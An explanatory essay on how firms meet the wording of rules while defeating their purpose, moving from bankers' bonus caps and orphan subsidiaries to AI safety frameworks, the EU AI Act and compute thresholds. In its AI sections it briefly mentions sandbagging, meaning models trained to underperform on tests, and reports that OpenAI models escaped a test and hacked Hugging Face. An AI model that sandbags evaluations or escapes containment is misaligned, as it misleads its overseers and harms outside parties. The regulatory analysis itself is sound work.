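# Why AI safety commitments drift toward literal compliance, and how to write obligations that reach the underlying structure

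## What literal compliance is and how AI companies came to make safety promises

Literal compliance means meeting the wording of an obligation without achieving its intended result. Regulators have long struggled with it in tax, company law and finance, where a firm can often achieve a forbidden result through an arrangement the rule does not mention. It became a problem for AI in 2023, when the companies that build the most capable models began promising governments that they would test those models for dangerous abilities and manage what they found. Some of those promises have since become law. The AI record is short, so it helps to begin with the European Union's cap on bankers' bonuses, an older rule whose results economists have had a decade to measure.

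### The cap on bankers' bonuses

*Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023), a review by three Bank of England staff, sets out the case for capping bankers' bonuses, which came out of the financial crisis of 2007–08. A bank that no government dares let fail keeps the profit when a bet succeeds and leaves part of the loss to taxpayers when it fails. The bank therefore has a reason to offer its staff large bonuses for successful bets and no penalty for failed ones.

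A 2013 EU directive limited the pay of banks' "material risk-takers", the employees whose work can change how much risk a bank carries. From 2014, their variable pay (mostly bonuses) could be at most 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. As Harris and colleagues stress, the directive capped this ratio but not total pay or the bonus itself. A bank could therefore lower the ratio by raising fixed pay.

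HSBC did that openly. It created a "fixed pay allowance" for its directors and other risk-takers, who numbered 665 senior managers according to Private Banker International. HSBC's *Directors' Remuneration Report* (2015) gives the figures for its chief executive, Stuart Gulliver, and the last row is calculated from them.

| Stuart Gulliver's pay, £000 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 1,250 | 1,250 |
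| Cash in place of a pension | 625 | 625 |
| Fixed pay allowance | none | 1,700 |
| All fixed pay | 1,875 | 3,575 |
| Variable pay | 5,500 | 3,402 |
| Fixed and variable pay together | 7,375 | 6,977 |
| Variable pay as a share of fixed pay | 293% | 95% |

If HSBC had left his fixed pay alone, the 200% cap would have limited his variable pay to £3.75 million and his total pay to £5.625 million. With the allowance, he received almost £7 million, about 5% less than the year before. The allowance also counted as fixed pay when the bank calculated the cap, so his maximum bonus rose from £3.75 million to £7.15 million. *The EBA clamp down on role-based allowances* (2014), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes how such allowances made room for higher bonuses while giving banks more flexibility than a higher salary would.

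HSBC's stated reason was competition for staff with banks outside the EU. HSBC's *Directors' Remuneration Report* (2014) calculates a director's maximum allowance as half of target total pay, minus salary and pension cash, so the bank started from the total it wanted to pay and worked backwards. It cut the maximum variable award from 900% of salary to 200% of fixed pay, and it paid the directors' allowance in shares that they had to hold, most of them for more than five years. But the allowance carried no performance conditions and was exempt from malus (cancelling a deferred award before it is due) and clawback (recovering one already paid), so the bank could no longer withhold that money from an executive after a disaster.

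In October 2014 the EU's bank regulator, the European Banking Authority, responded with *EBA discloses probe into EU bankers allowances*, which reported that 39 institutions classed allowances of this kind as fixed pay. To count as fixed, an allowance had to be permanent, predetermined, transparent to staff and irrevocable. Most of the allowances failed this test, chiefly because the bank could adjust or withdraw them at will. The regulator told national supervisors to have those allowances reclassified as variable pay by the end of the year. Out-Law News reported that a follow-up review of 35 institutions found eight had broken the cap rules in 2014. In a later paper, covered in City A.M.'s *European Banking Authority decrees role-based allowances do count as bonuses*, the regulator added allowances "that provide incentives to take risks" to what counts as variable pay. That brought the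 test closer to the cap's purpose, but a bank could still meet all the requirements by making the allowance permanent, without paying any less.

Pay did shift as the Gulliver figures suggest. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) used regulatory data from six large UK banks for 2014 to 2019. For the bankers most constrained by the cap, growth in total pay did not slow, and money moved from bonus to fixed pay. This group was small, since only about 4% of the risk-takers who received bonuses in a given year were close to the 200% limit.

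It is much less clear whether the cap made banks safer. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation regulation in banking*, found that banks replaced executives' lost bonuses with higher fixed pay. They found no fall in risk-taking, though they call this evidence "only suggestive". Koetter was blunter in *Study on Europe's top bankers*, a press release on the same research, where he said the cap "misses its target" and compared guaranteed pay to insurance, which may even encourage gambling. The study covered 130 board members at 45 institutions from three years before the decision to three years after, when the European debt crisis and new capital rules were also changing how banks behaved.

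Britain abolished its cap in October 2023, which made it possible to test the opposite change. The Bank of England's *Remuneration*, the regulators' consultation paper on the change, had argued that the growth of fixed pay left banks less able to cut costs in a downturn. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, compared UK banks with EU banks, which still had the cap. After the repeal, the risk of extreme losses did not rise, but borrowing did, and so did systematic risk, meaning how strongly a bank's shares move with the whole market (by 15 to 22% of the average). Top managers' variable pay rose by about 32% and their fixed pay fell by about 15%. The cap may therefore have had some restraining effect, but I don't think the two bodies of work settle the matter. The evidence that banks rearranged pay is strong, while the evidence on risk is mixed.

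### The vocabulary

Three terms distinguish the parts of this case. The effect is what a rule is meant to secure or prevent, here less reward for reckless bets and so fewer of them. The instrument is what an inspector can check to judge compliance, here the ratio of variable to fixed pay. The structure is all the corporate, contractual and technical arrangements, incentives and decision rights through which the firm produces the effect. At HSBC, the structure included a pay committee that set a target total and then divided it into parts.

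An underlying structure can outlast a rule by years. De Angelis and colleagues sorted UK banks by how heavily they had relied on bonuses in 2013, before the bonus cap. After the cap ended a decade later, the ratio of variable to fixed pay for top managers rose nearly twice as much at the bonus-heavy banks as at the others.

Whether the allowances defeated the rule depends on what the rule was for. They defeated it if the aim was to make bankers' pay smaller. But if the aim was to weaken the link between a gamble and its reward, a truly fixed allowance serves it in part, since the banker receives the money whether or not the gamble succeeds. Gulliver's variable pay did fall by more than £2 million. However, an allowance that the bank can withdraw after a bad year works much as a bonus does.

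Literal compliance means meeting a rule's wording without securing its effect, whatever the motive. A bank that raised salaries to keep its staff could comply literally without anyone intending to defeat the bonus cap. Creative compliance is the narrower case in which someone deliberately arranges a firm's affairs to meet the wording and defeat the purpose without breaking the law. A bank that designed an allowance to behave like a bonus and pass as salary was attempting this. A bank that paid a bonus of three times fixed pay and reported it as such would have broken the rule openly, with no need for any such design.

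The line between the last two can shift after the fact. Banks that had classed revocable allowances as fixed believed, or at least maintained, that they were complying with the wording, until the regulator interpreted it differently. Compliance can also change slowly from within. This drift is a shift from achieving a commitment's intended effect to satisfying only its wording, and it happens through reinterpretation, reclassification or revision.

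A drafter who wants to prevent all this can choose among five forms of duty. The right-hand column shows how each might be written for bankers' pay. Only the first example is the actual cap.

| Form | What it is | A version for bankers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | An obligation whose conditions an inspector can check without judging its purpose | Variable pay may not exceed 200% of fixed pay |
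| Principle | A general standard that someone must interpret in each case | Pay must not encourage excessive risk |
| Outcome obligation | A duty to achieve or avoid a result, with the means left to the firm | Trading losses must stay below a stated share of capital |
| Management-based regulation | A duty to make, publish and follow one's own risk-management plan | The bank must publish a plan for keeping pay from rewarding recklessness, and follow it |
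| Structural obligation | A duty on the firm's arrangements, decision rights or incentives, and not on one named act, document or model | Anyone who gains when a bet succeeds must lose when it fails, under whatever name the pay goes |

The banking rules already contained something like the last row, which looks the hardest to escape. Malus and clawback expose a banker to later losses, but they applied only to variable pay, so neither they nor the cap covered the allowance. Even where they do apply, Harris and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a bank restores the appetite for risk by making the bonus rise faster than the share price.

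### From promises to statutes

AI companies made their first broad set of safety promises to a government in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight, including promises to "red-team" models (attack them on purpose to find out what harm they can do), guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and publish reports on what the systems can and cannot do. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

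Under a scope clause, any of these promises that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company slightly behind its rivals could thus release a model with the same dangerous abilities as theirs without those promises applying to it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for a second round of signatories in September, instead set the threshold at the most advanced model the company itself had made. Both versions defined the covered models relative to existing ones, so the threshold moved with each new system.

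In the next round, companies agreed to write down their own limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in early 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable, taking input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, says that in the extreme they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that point. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

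A few companies already had such documents, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already described the approach, which it called "responsible capability scaling", in which companies assess the risks, set thresholds and commit to specific safeguards in advance. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that, around the Paris summit, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks and Google DeepMind updated its own.

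A frontier safety framework sets out which AI capabilities a company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is a set of conditional promises. A hypothetical one might read: "If our model can guide someone with basic biology training through making a dangerous virus, we will not release it until we have installed filters that block such help and outside experts have tried and failed to get past them." The intended effect is that nobody gets this help from the model. The instruments for achieving it are the test, the filters and the word "release". But the company could give the unfiltered model to thousands of a business partner's customers, call this a limited preview and claim that it had not released the model.

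Wildeford defends voluntary promises as a normal first stage of regulation. Aviation moved from airlines' own practices to industry standards and then to binding rules, and courts can judge negligence against a practice that most of an industry has adopted. But he warns that a company can withdraw a promise whenever it likes with few immediate consequences, as Google did in early 2025 with its pledge to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance. He also doubts that there will be decades to develop rules for AI, as there were for aviation.

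California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a framework. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. In the EU, duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and companies that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to adopting a framework. Under this largely management-based regulation, a company may now face a penalty for departing from its framework, but it still writes much of the wording that officials will judge it against.

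## Why firms meet the wording of a rule and keep what it was meant to stop

Firms also get round wording they did not help write. In the 1980s, well-known British companies kept debts out of their accounts by borrowing through companies they controlled but the law did not treat as theirs. The legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied how this worked, and their explanation applies well beyond accounting.

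### The orphan subsidiary

A company that controls other companies must publish group accounts, which combine its subsidiaries' debts and losses with its own. Otherwise it could put its riskiest business in a separate company and show investors only the rest. The definition of a subsidiary therefore determined which companies the accounts had to cover. Under the *Companies Act 1985*, company B was a subsidiary of A "if (but only if)" A held more than half of B's equity share capital, or was a shareholder in B and controlled the composition of its board. A controlled the board's composition if it could appoint or remove a majority of the directors without anyone else's consent.

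McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes one of the simplest ways to escape both tests:

1. A sets up B with two classes of share, ordinary and preference, each making up half of the capital.
2. A takes the ordinary shares and its bank takes the preference shares. A now holds exactly half, which is not "more than half".
3. A and the bank each appoint half of the directors, say three each, so A cannot appoint a majority.
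4. Each of A's directors gets two votes and each of the bank's directors gets one. A wins every disagreement by six votes to three.

The Act counted directors and ignored their votes, so B was not a subsidiary. McBarnet calls such a company an orphan subsidiary.

Suppose A has £100 million of assets and £40 million of debt, and wants to buy a £50 million office block entirely with borrowed money. It has B borrow the money and buy the building. These figures ignore B's small share capital.

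| £ million | A's accounts without B | B | Group accounts with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Debt | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Shareholders' equity | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Debt as a share of equity | 67% | – | 150% |

If A has promised its existing lenders to keep debt below 100% of equity, it cannot buy the building openly. With B left out of the accounts, A seems to have room to borrow more. If the building then loses £20 million in value, accounts that include B would show equity of £40 million and debt at 225% of equity, while accounts without B would show no change. Lenders and share analysts rely on these ratios, so leaving B out could raise a company's share price, its managers' performance pay and its capacity to borrow. The Accounting Standards Board's *Financial Reporting Standard 5* (1994) points out that the asset disappears from the accounts along with the debt, so readers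 also underestimate the size of the business.

Parliament wanted investors and lenders to see all the debt a group controls. To achieve this, it relied on counts of shares and directors, but Company A changed both counts and kept control.

Officials had made this easier by insisting on the wording. In the Argyll case of 1981, prosecutors won against directors who had included in their group accounts a company that they had not yet fully acquired. The directors argued that they already controlled the company in substance and that including it gave a truer picture. The Department of Trade then stated that companies had to follow the specific definitions. According to McBarnet, companies with orphan subsidiaries used the case in their own defence, arguing that they had to leave out any company that did not meet the definition.

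### Substance over form

Accountants responded before Parliament did. In December 1985 the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales advised companies to account for a transaction by its economic substance, not merely its legal form. Two years later a minister told MPs that the government was still considering the issue (Hansard, 1987).

The *Companies Act 1989* then widened the definition for group accounts. B now also counted as A's subsidiary if A had a "participating interest" in it and "actually exercises a dominant influence over it", or managed the two companies as one. *Provisions supplementing s. 736* (1991) dealt with the double votes by defining control of a board as the right to appoint directors who held a majority of its votes, however many directors that was.

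In Hansard (1992), another minister reported that the new definition had brought some schemes back onto balance sheets. The drafters had refused to define its broad terms any further, to avoid giving companies new wording to exploit, but companies exploited the broad terms themselves. In a "deadlocked joint venture", two companies each took half of a vehicle and claimed that neither actually exercised control, so its debts appeared in neither company's accounts.

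The 1994 accounting standard, FRS 5, went further by requiring companies to include in their accounts any "quasi-subsidiary", a vehicle that falls outside the legal definition of a subsidiary but that the company controls and benefits from as if it were one. Accountants decide who controls a vehicle by asking who directs its policies in practice, and who benefits by asking who bears the risk. The standard also requires them to consider what the other parties receive, since a party that receives only a lender's return is probably a lender. If the bank in the example receives something like interest on its preference shares, while A gains or loses with the price of the building, B belongs in A's accounts. A deadlocked venture is harder to classify, because two owners who really share the risk equally can still say that neither of them controls it.

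FRS 5 lasted until 2015, when a new standard replaced it, according to ICAEW's *FRS 5 Reporting the Substance of Transactions*. The new standard defines control more broadly, as the power to govern another entity's policies so as to benefit from its activities. Meeting the old, precise test of holding more than half of the votes now only creates a presumption of control, which a company can rebut in exceptional cases, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Accounting Standards and Guidance*.

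### Who takes the opportunity

McBarnet and Whelan's explanation has two parts. One is formalism, the habit of applying a rule by its wording without regard to its purpose. A firm can see from a sharp definition exactly which arrangements fall outside it. If lawmakers respond with another sharp definition, the firm can switch to an arrangement that falls outside that one too. British employers, for example, had to pay national insurance on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms began paying bonuses in shares that staff could sell at once. The government extended the charge to commodities traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then switched to fine wine, which staff could also sell at once but was not traded on a recognised exchange.

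Formalism creates the opportunity, but a firm needs both a motive and resources to take it. To set up an orphan subsidiary, a firm needed a cooperative bank, lawyers willing to defend the result, and managers who saw the law as "a material to be worked on" rather than a policy to carry out. Such managers need not be unusually greedy. When Britain began to charge value added tax on heating fuel, some universities sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in place. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax and sold the university hot water, which was untaxed.

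This research relied on interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and businesspeople. The interviews are good evidence of how the schemes worked and how their designers justified them. McBarnet also says creative compliance is pervasive, but interviews cannot show how many firms considered such a scheme and rejected it.

### The firm's choice as an inequality

Suppose a firm is choosing between real compliance and a restructuring that meets only the wording. It gains by restructuring when

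**V + C > R + p × F**

- **V** is the value to the firm of keeping what the rule was meant to stop. For company A, this is the benefit of borrowing that its lenders cannot see.
- **C** is any further cost of real compliance, such as renegotiating existing loans.
- **R** is the cost of restructuring, including lawyers' fees and whatever the bank charges for its help.
- **p** is the probability that an authority successfully challenges the arrangement.
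- **F** is what the firm then loses, including any fine, the cost of undoing the scheme and damage to its reputation.

If V is £3 million, C is £1 million, R is £0.5 million, p is 10% and F is £10 million, the left side is £4 million and the right side is £1.5 million, so the firm restructures. With the other figures unchanged, real compliance would become cheaper only if p rose above 35%.

The firm could also break the rule openly and keep V without incurring R. McBarnet explains that a scheme is often safer because the firm can argue that it followed the law, and even if a court disagrees, the firm usually avoids the penalties and stigma of simple lawbreaking. She has called this "fraud insurance". In the inequality, incurring R reduces F.

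The same calculation applies to the hypothetical AI company that promised filters and then called an unfiltered release a "limited preview". V is the revenue from the preview, and C is the cost of building and testing the filters. R is close to zero, because the company wrote the promise and can decide what "release" covers. If no law backs the promise, F is mostly lost reputation.

### Why compliance drifts

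All these quantities change over time, so a firm that complied fully at first may later find that full compliance is no longer in its interest. A promise about dangerous capabilities costs a firm almost nothing while no model has them. V and C become large only when a model fails the test, perhaps with customers waiting and a rival about to launch. The managers may have meant the promise when they made it, but keeping it now costs the firm much more.

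R tends to fall because the first firm to use a device pays for the legal work and later firms copy it. Even a defeat in court can help advisers design the next scheme. British judges rejected one tax scheme after observing that its circular transactions had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Advisers then designed schemes with a recorded business purpose and a longer timetable.

The chance of a challenge can also fall. McBarnet found that firms may treat a regulator's silence as approval and build on it. The panel that enforced British accounting standards had strong powers from 1991, but by 2001 it had used FRS 5 only once, against a small company. As more firms adopt a practice, it does less damage to any one firm's reputation. *Creative Non-compliance* (Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, 2021) cites research by Donovan in which creative compliance becomes an "accepted baseline"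 in an industry, and sometimes an expectation.

Drift can also reverse. The 1989 Act made orphan subsidiaries harder to build and easier to challenge. A new and broad standard may deter firms simply because they cannot tell how a regulator will use it. David Tweedie, who chaired the Accounting Standards Board, compared such a standard to a cross-eyed javelin thrower, who may not win but keeps the crowd on edge. This deterrence fades if the regulator never comes close to enforcing the standard.

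### A simulation of firms that learn where the line is

Because the effect of a clear rule is hard to isolate in real markets, Xufeng He (2026) used a simulation in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*. The paper examines whether "computable" rules, which governments write so precisely that software can check compliance, also make it easier for firms to find the edge of what is legal.

Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. Every firm has a risk score for its actual conduct, and a firm complies with the law if its score is at or below a legal threshold. In each period, a firm chooses one of seven strategies, each of which gradually moves its score towards a set distance from the threshold.

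| Strategy | Target distance inside the threshold | Compliance cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-compliance | 0.220 | 0.210 | 0.030 |
| Ordinary compliance | 0.120 | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| Lean compliance | 0.070 | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Boundary testing | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Aggressive edge | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.165 |
| Loophole shifting | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.205 |
| Open non-compliance | −0.030 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

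Loophole shifting is the closest to creative compliance. A firm that does it stays further inside the threshold than a firm that tests the boundary, but it does more harm.

A firm's reward is its profit minus compliance costs, expected penalties, adjustment costs and reputational damage. These terms roughly match those in the inequality. Firms learn by trial and error, updating their estimate of each strategy's reward in each situation. They also copy profitable competitors, and do so more often when the rules are clearer.

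The simulation compares five kinds of regulation, running each 30 times with matched random seeds. The results are averages over the last 30% of each run. "Near the line" means no more than 0.045 inside the threshold, and harm is measured as an index.

| Regulation | Share of firms near the line | Harm | Share of firms over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rules that never change | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0.223 |
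| Clear rules that never change | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| Clear rules, updated when harm or crowding rises | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
| Clear rules, with a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Clear rules with an anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.211 |

More firms operated close to the line under clear static rules than under vague ones, and they did more harm. Updating the rules reduced harm slightly but hardly changed how many firms operated close to the line, because they moved when it did. The learning regulator did better, but it changed the rules far more often than any other regulator.

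The anti-gaming design kept the expected number of audits the same but made it harder to predict which firms near the line would be audited. It also added an outcome check that triggered intervention when a noisy and partly delayed measure of harm rose too high, even if firms had met the wording. In a smaller set of 12 runs, removing the outcome check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, which undid most of the gain. Removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. Increasing audits by a third, without either feature, left harm at 0.196.

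This gives some support for adding a duty on outcomes to a precise rule, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. All the data are synthetic, and the figures for each strategy are design choices, not estimates from a real industry. The model also assumed that clear rules come with faster adjustment by firms, more copying and more harmful loopholes. When the simulation changed only the precision of the regulator's measurements, making them more precise, the share of firms near the line was 0.376 and harm was 0.179, not far from the results for vague rules. Most of the damage therefore came from the assumed changes in adjustment, copying and loopholes.

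In the model, vague static rules with no outcome check did about as well as the anti-gaming design. But the model leaves out courts, lobbying and differing legal advice, where vagueness causes the most trouble in practice. The British accounting panel had broad powers but rarely dared to use them.

The simulation is also weaker evidence about loopholes than its title suggests. With clear static rules, loophole shifting fell from 14.5% to 11.4% of firms' choices, while more firms broke the rules outright. The anti-gaming design brought loophole shifting back up to 12.6%. When the simulation varied the penalties under clear static rules, about half of firms' choices were open non-compliance, far more than McBarnet's account of real companies would suggest. The results fit firms crowding just inside a limit better than firms using loopholes to avoid it. Higher penalties reduced open breaches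 but widened the gap in crowding between clear and vague rules, perhaps because a penalty for crossing a line gives firms a reason to stop just short of it.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

The inequality describes a firm that knows what a rule is for and calculates whether to evade it. Firms can also end up meeting only the wording of a rule for other reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

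A firm may honestly not know what the rule requires. In securitisation, for example, a company moves assets such as loans into a separate vehicle that raises money against them. In 1991 the Accounting Standards Board proposed keeping most of these assets on the original company's balance sheet. Some respondents wanted all the assets and debts shown, because they thought a balance sheet should help readers predict future cash flows. Others thought it should show the most the company could lose, which was much less. Both groups based their arguments on the substance of the arrangement. The Board eventually required some companies to show both figures together.

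A firm can fall outside a legal definition by accident. Out-Law reported on a Court of Appeal ruling under which a company could stop being a subsidiary without its directors intending it, though the ruling could also help firms that wanted to manipulate their structure. But honest confusion should produce errors in both directions, including some that cost the firm money. If every doubtful reading favours the firm, confusion is a poor explanation. The design of an arrangement is also evidence of intent. It is hard to see why anyone would split the directors equally and give one side double votes, except to keep control while failing a test that counts directors.

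The firm may also have promised something it cannot do. An AI company might commit to filters that nobody can bypass, then discover that no one knows how to build them. C in the inequality becomes enormous, so even a well-meaning company will be tempted to reinterpret the promise. But it can instead admit the problem and revise the promise openly. Its claim that it can't keep the promise looks weak if competitors are keeping the same one at a reasonable cost. HSBC made this kind of claim when it said it needed its pay allowances to compete with banks outside the EU, and outsiders could check that against rival banks' pay.

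A firm may also change its procedures because it has learned something. An AI company that replaces a poor test for dangerous capabilities with a better one departs from its original wording but improves on it. In the simulation, markets where firms learned faster had less harm, other things being equal, so learning does not always mean learning to cheat. Outsiders can tell improvement from drift only by checking whether the new test catches the dangers the old one was meant to catch.

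Finally, people sometimes try to serve a rule's purpose rather than do the least they can get away with. Meers and colleagues interviewed 47 people in Britain about the Covid-19 lockdown of 2020, and 38 admitted to breaking the rules. Most of the rule-breakers said they had kept to the purpose of the restrictions, for example by walking outdoors with a father who lived alone, two metres apart, before the rules allowed it. The researchers call this "creative non-compliance", the reverse of what McBarnet found in business. Many participants were also angry about a government adviser who had driven more than 200 miles during the lockdown, and some complained that he had used the letter of the rules against their spirit. Such anger is part of F for any firm whose literal compliance becomes public.

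The sample was not representative, and it consisted of individuals with little money at stake. Even so, a sense of obligation affects what some people do, and the inequality leaves it out. Including it would add a cost to the right-hand side, large for managers who see a rule as a policy to carry out and close to zero for those who see it as something to bend to their advantage.

Appeals to the spirit of a rule can also be self-serving. One interviewee had gone into a friend's house before the rules allowed it. She said she had used her common sense, but that it was fair to criticise others who "tweak the rules". The Argyll directors said breaking the wording of the rule gave a truer picture, though companies can have other reasons for wanting an acquisition in their accounts early. An AI company that departs from its framework may say it has kept to the framework's purpose. It may be right,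 but someone other than the company needs to be able to check.

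## How to name the effect and list the ways it can survive

An outsider can check whether a company has kept to a rule's purpose only if somebody wrote that purpose down. So before choosing any threshold or test, a drafter should state the effect the rule is meant to prevent. The drafter should then go through the draft term by term and list what a company could change to satisfy the wording while the effect continues.

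### The effect in one sentence

Take a made-up rule that borrows its parts from current AI laws:

> A company with annual revenue above $500 million may not release an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations until it has published a safety assessment, unless the model is solely for research.

(Operations are the single additions and multiplications that computers perform during training.) Asked what the rule should prevent, its drafter might answer "the release of large models without an assessment". That only repeats the rule, since "release", "large" and "assessment" are all instruments. This version describes the danger itself:

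> Someone runs an AI system that could help cause a catastrophe, without controls that would prevent it.

If a firm can make the sentence untrue by relabelling something, the sentence still contains an instrument. A firm can call a release a "limited preview", so the drafter has to remove "release". The drafter can keep "catastrophe" and specify its size. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, puts it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. "Controls that would prevent it" is too vague for an inspector to enforce, but the sentence is there for the drafter to compare with the enforceable wording.

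Some rules, like the cap on bankers' bonuses, may have two purposes. The drafter should then write a separate sentence and list for each one.

### Going through the terms

Most rules specify who is covered, what triggers the duty, which act the firm must perform or avoid, and who is exempt. For each term, the drafter asks what the firm could change while the effect sentence stays true. For the made-up rule:

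- **Who is covered.** A smaller partner could train and release the model. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which blocks the simplest version. But "affiliate" then needs a definition, and the orphan subsidiaries of the 1980s showed what firms can do with one of those.
- **The trigger.** The firm could reach the same capability with fewer training operations.
- **The act.** The firm could use the model only inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A duty that starts at release does not reach what a model does during testing.
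- **The exemption.** The firm could call the project research.

The inequality from the previous section helps rank these routes. A route that needs only a new label takes almost no effort, so it deserves attention before one that needs a new company and a willing partner. The drafter should also record whether anyone has used each route or whether it is only a prediction.

### Avoision and the EU AI Act

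Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, made such a list for the EU AI Act. They call the conduct "avoision", an existing legal term for behaviour between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include a manoeuvre only if it meets three tests:

1. It complies with the letter of the law.
2. It runs contrary to the law's intent in some way.
3. It makes economic sense for the firm, for example by cutting the cost of compliance.

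None of the tests depends on what the firm was thinking, so avoision covers slightly more than creative compliance. The economic test restates the earlier inequality in words. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has a reason to escape the duties, but a strong reason to avoid openly breaking the law.

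They sort the manoeuvres into three tiers, according to how much of the Act the firm escapes.

**Leaving the scope** removes every duty. A hiring service could run its AI outside the EU and have staff there read the results before deciding on applicants in France. It would then argue that only a human decision, not the AI's output, reached the EU. The Act's preamble partly addresses this by covering output "intended to be used in the Union", but the firm could still dispute whether the final decision counts as AI output. If the staff accept nearly every recommendation, the applicants suffer the same errors as before.

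**Entering an exemption** removes some or all of the duties. The Act exempts AI built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and does not clearly exclude commercial research from this exemption. A firm could build a model or dataset as exempt research, knowing that some of it would probably end up in products, since the same teams often do both research and product work.

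**Moving to a lighter category** lets a firm reduce its duties without breaking the law. General-purpose models with "systemic risk" carry extra duties, and one trigger for that category is training that uses more than 10^25 operations. A firm could use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below that threshold.

For this last tier, Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler designed a small vehicle in 2001 to count as a "light truck", because environmental rules were easier on trucks than on passenger cars. But imported light trucks were taxed, so in their account the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then tore out the rear seats and seatbelts, which made them trucks again. Each law had a workable definition, and the company chose whichever label was cheaper at each stage. A drafter should therefore also check how other laws classify the same thing.

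Most of the AI examples are predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision under the Act had been documented when they wrote, and that courts might reject some of the arguments. They rely on older cases, such as seed producers who used radiation and chemicals to alter crops once the EU regulated genetic modification. Some of those cases went badly for the firm. When Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply because the conduct took place on remote servers, the court refused to dismiss the claim.

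A drafter should not copy their whole list. One entry is "sandbagging", where a developer trains a model to underperform on the tests that decide its category. They compare this to Volkswagen's emissions devices, but Volkswagen broke the law, so sandbagging may well fail their own first criterion. Other entries, such as using open-source releases to weaken competitors, undermine only the Act's aim of fair competition, so they don't belong on a list about catastrophes.

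The tiers all concern escaping a duty, so they also leave out cases where a firm accepts the duty but performs it emptily, for instance by publishing a safety assessment built from easy tests. The list should include a row for these cases too.

### What happens to a compute threshold

The number of training operations, or training compute, became a legal trigger because it used to track capability fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in a post written with Google DeepMind staff that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. More compute meant a larger model trained on more text, which usually made the model more capable. Four developments have weakened this link between compute and capability.

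**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes 6 × parameters × tokens of compute, and running it takes 2 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, then runs the teacher over the same text to train a student with 200 billion parameters.

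| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Run the teacher for the student to imitate | 2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) | 0.4 × 10^26 |
| Train the student | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 0.24 × 10^26 |
| Everything behind the student | Sum of the above | 1.84 × 10^26 |

The student draws on 1.84 × 10^26 operations, but its own training accounts for only 2.4 × 10^25, less than a quarter of the made-up rule's threshold. Policies typically count only the student's run. How much of the teacher's ability the student keeps depends on the method. In an early and striking case cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

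**Later training stages.** After pre-training, developers teach a model to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the original compute. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore improve a great deal with 10% more compute and still finish at 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

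Anthropic has published figures that show the same thing. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another OpenAI model, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

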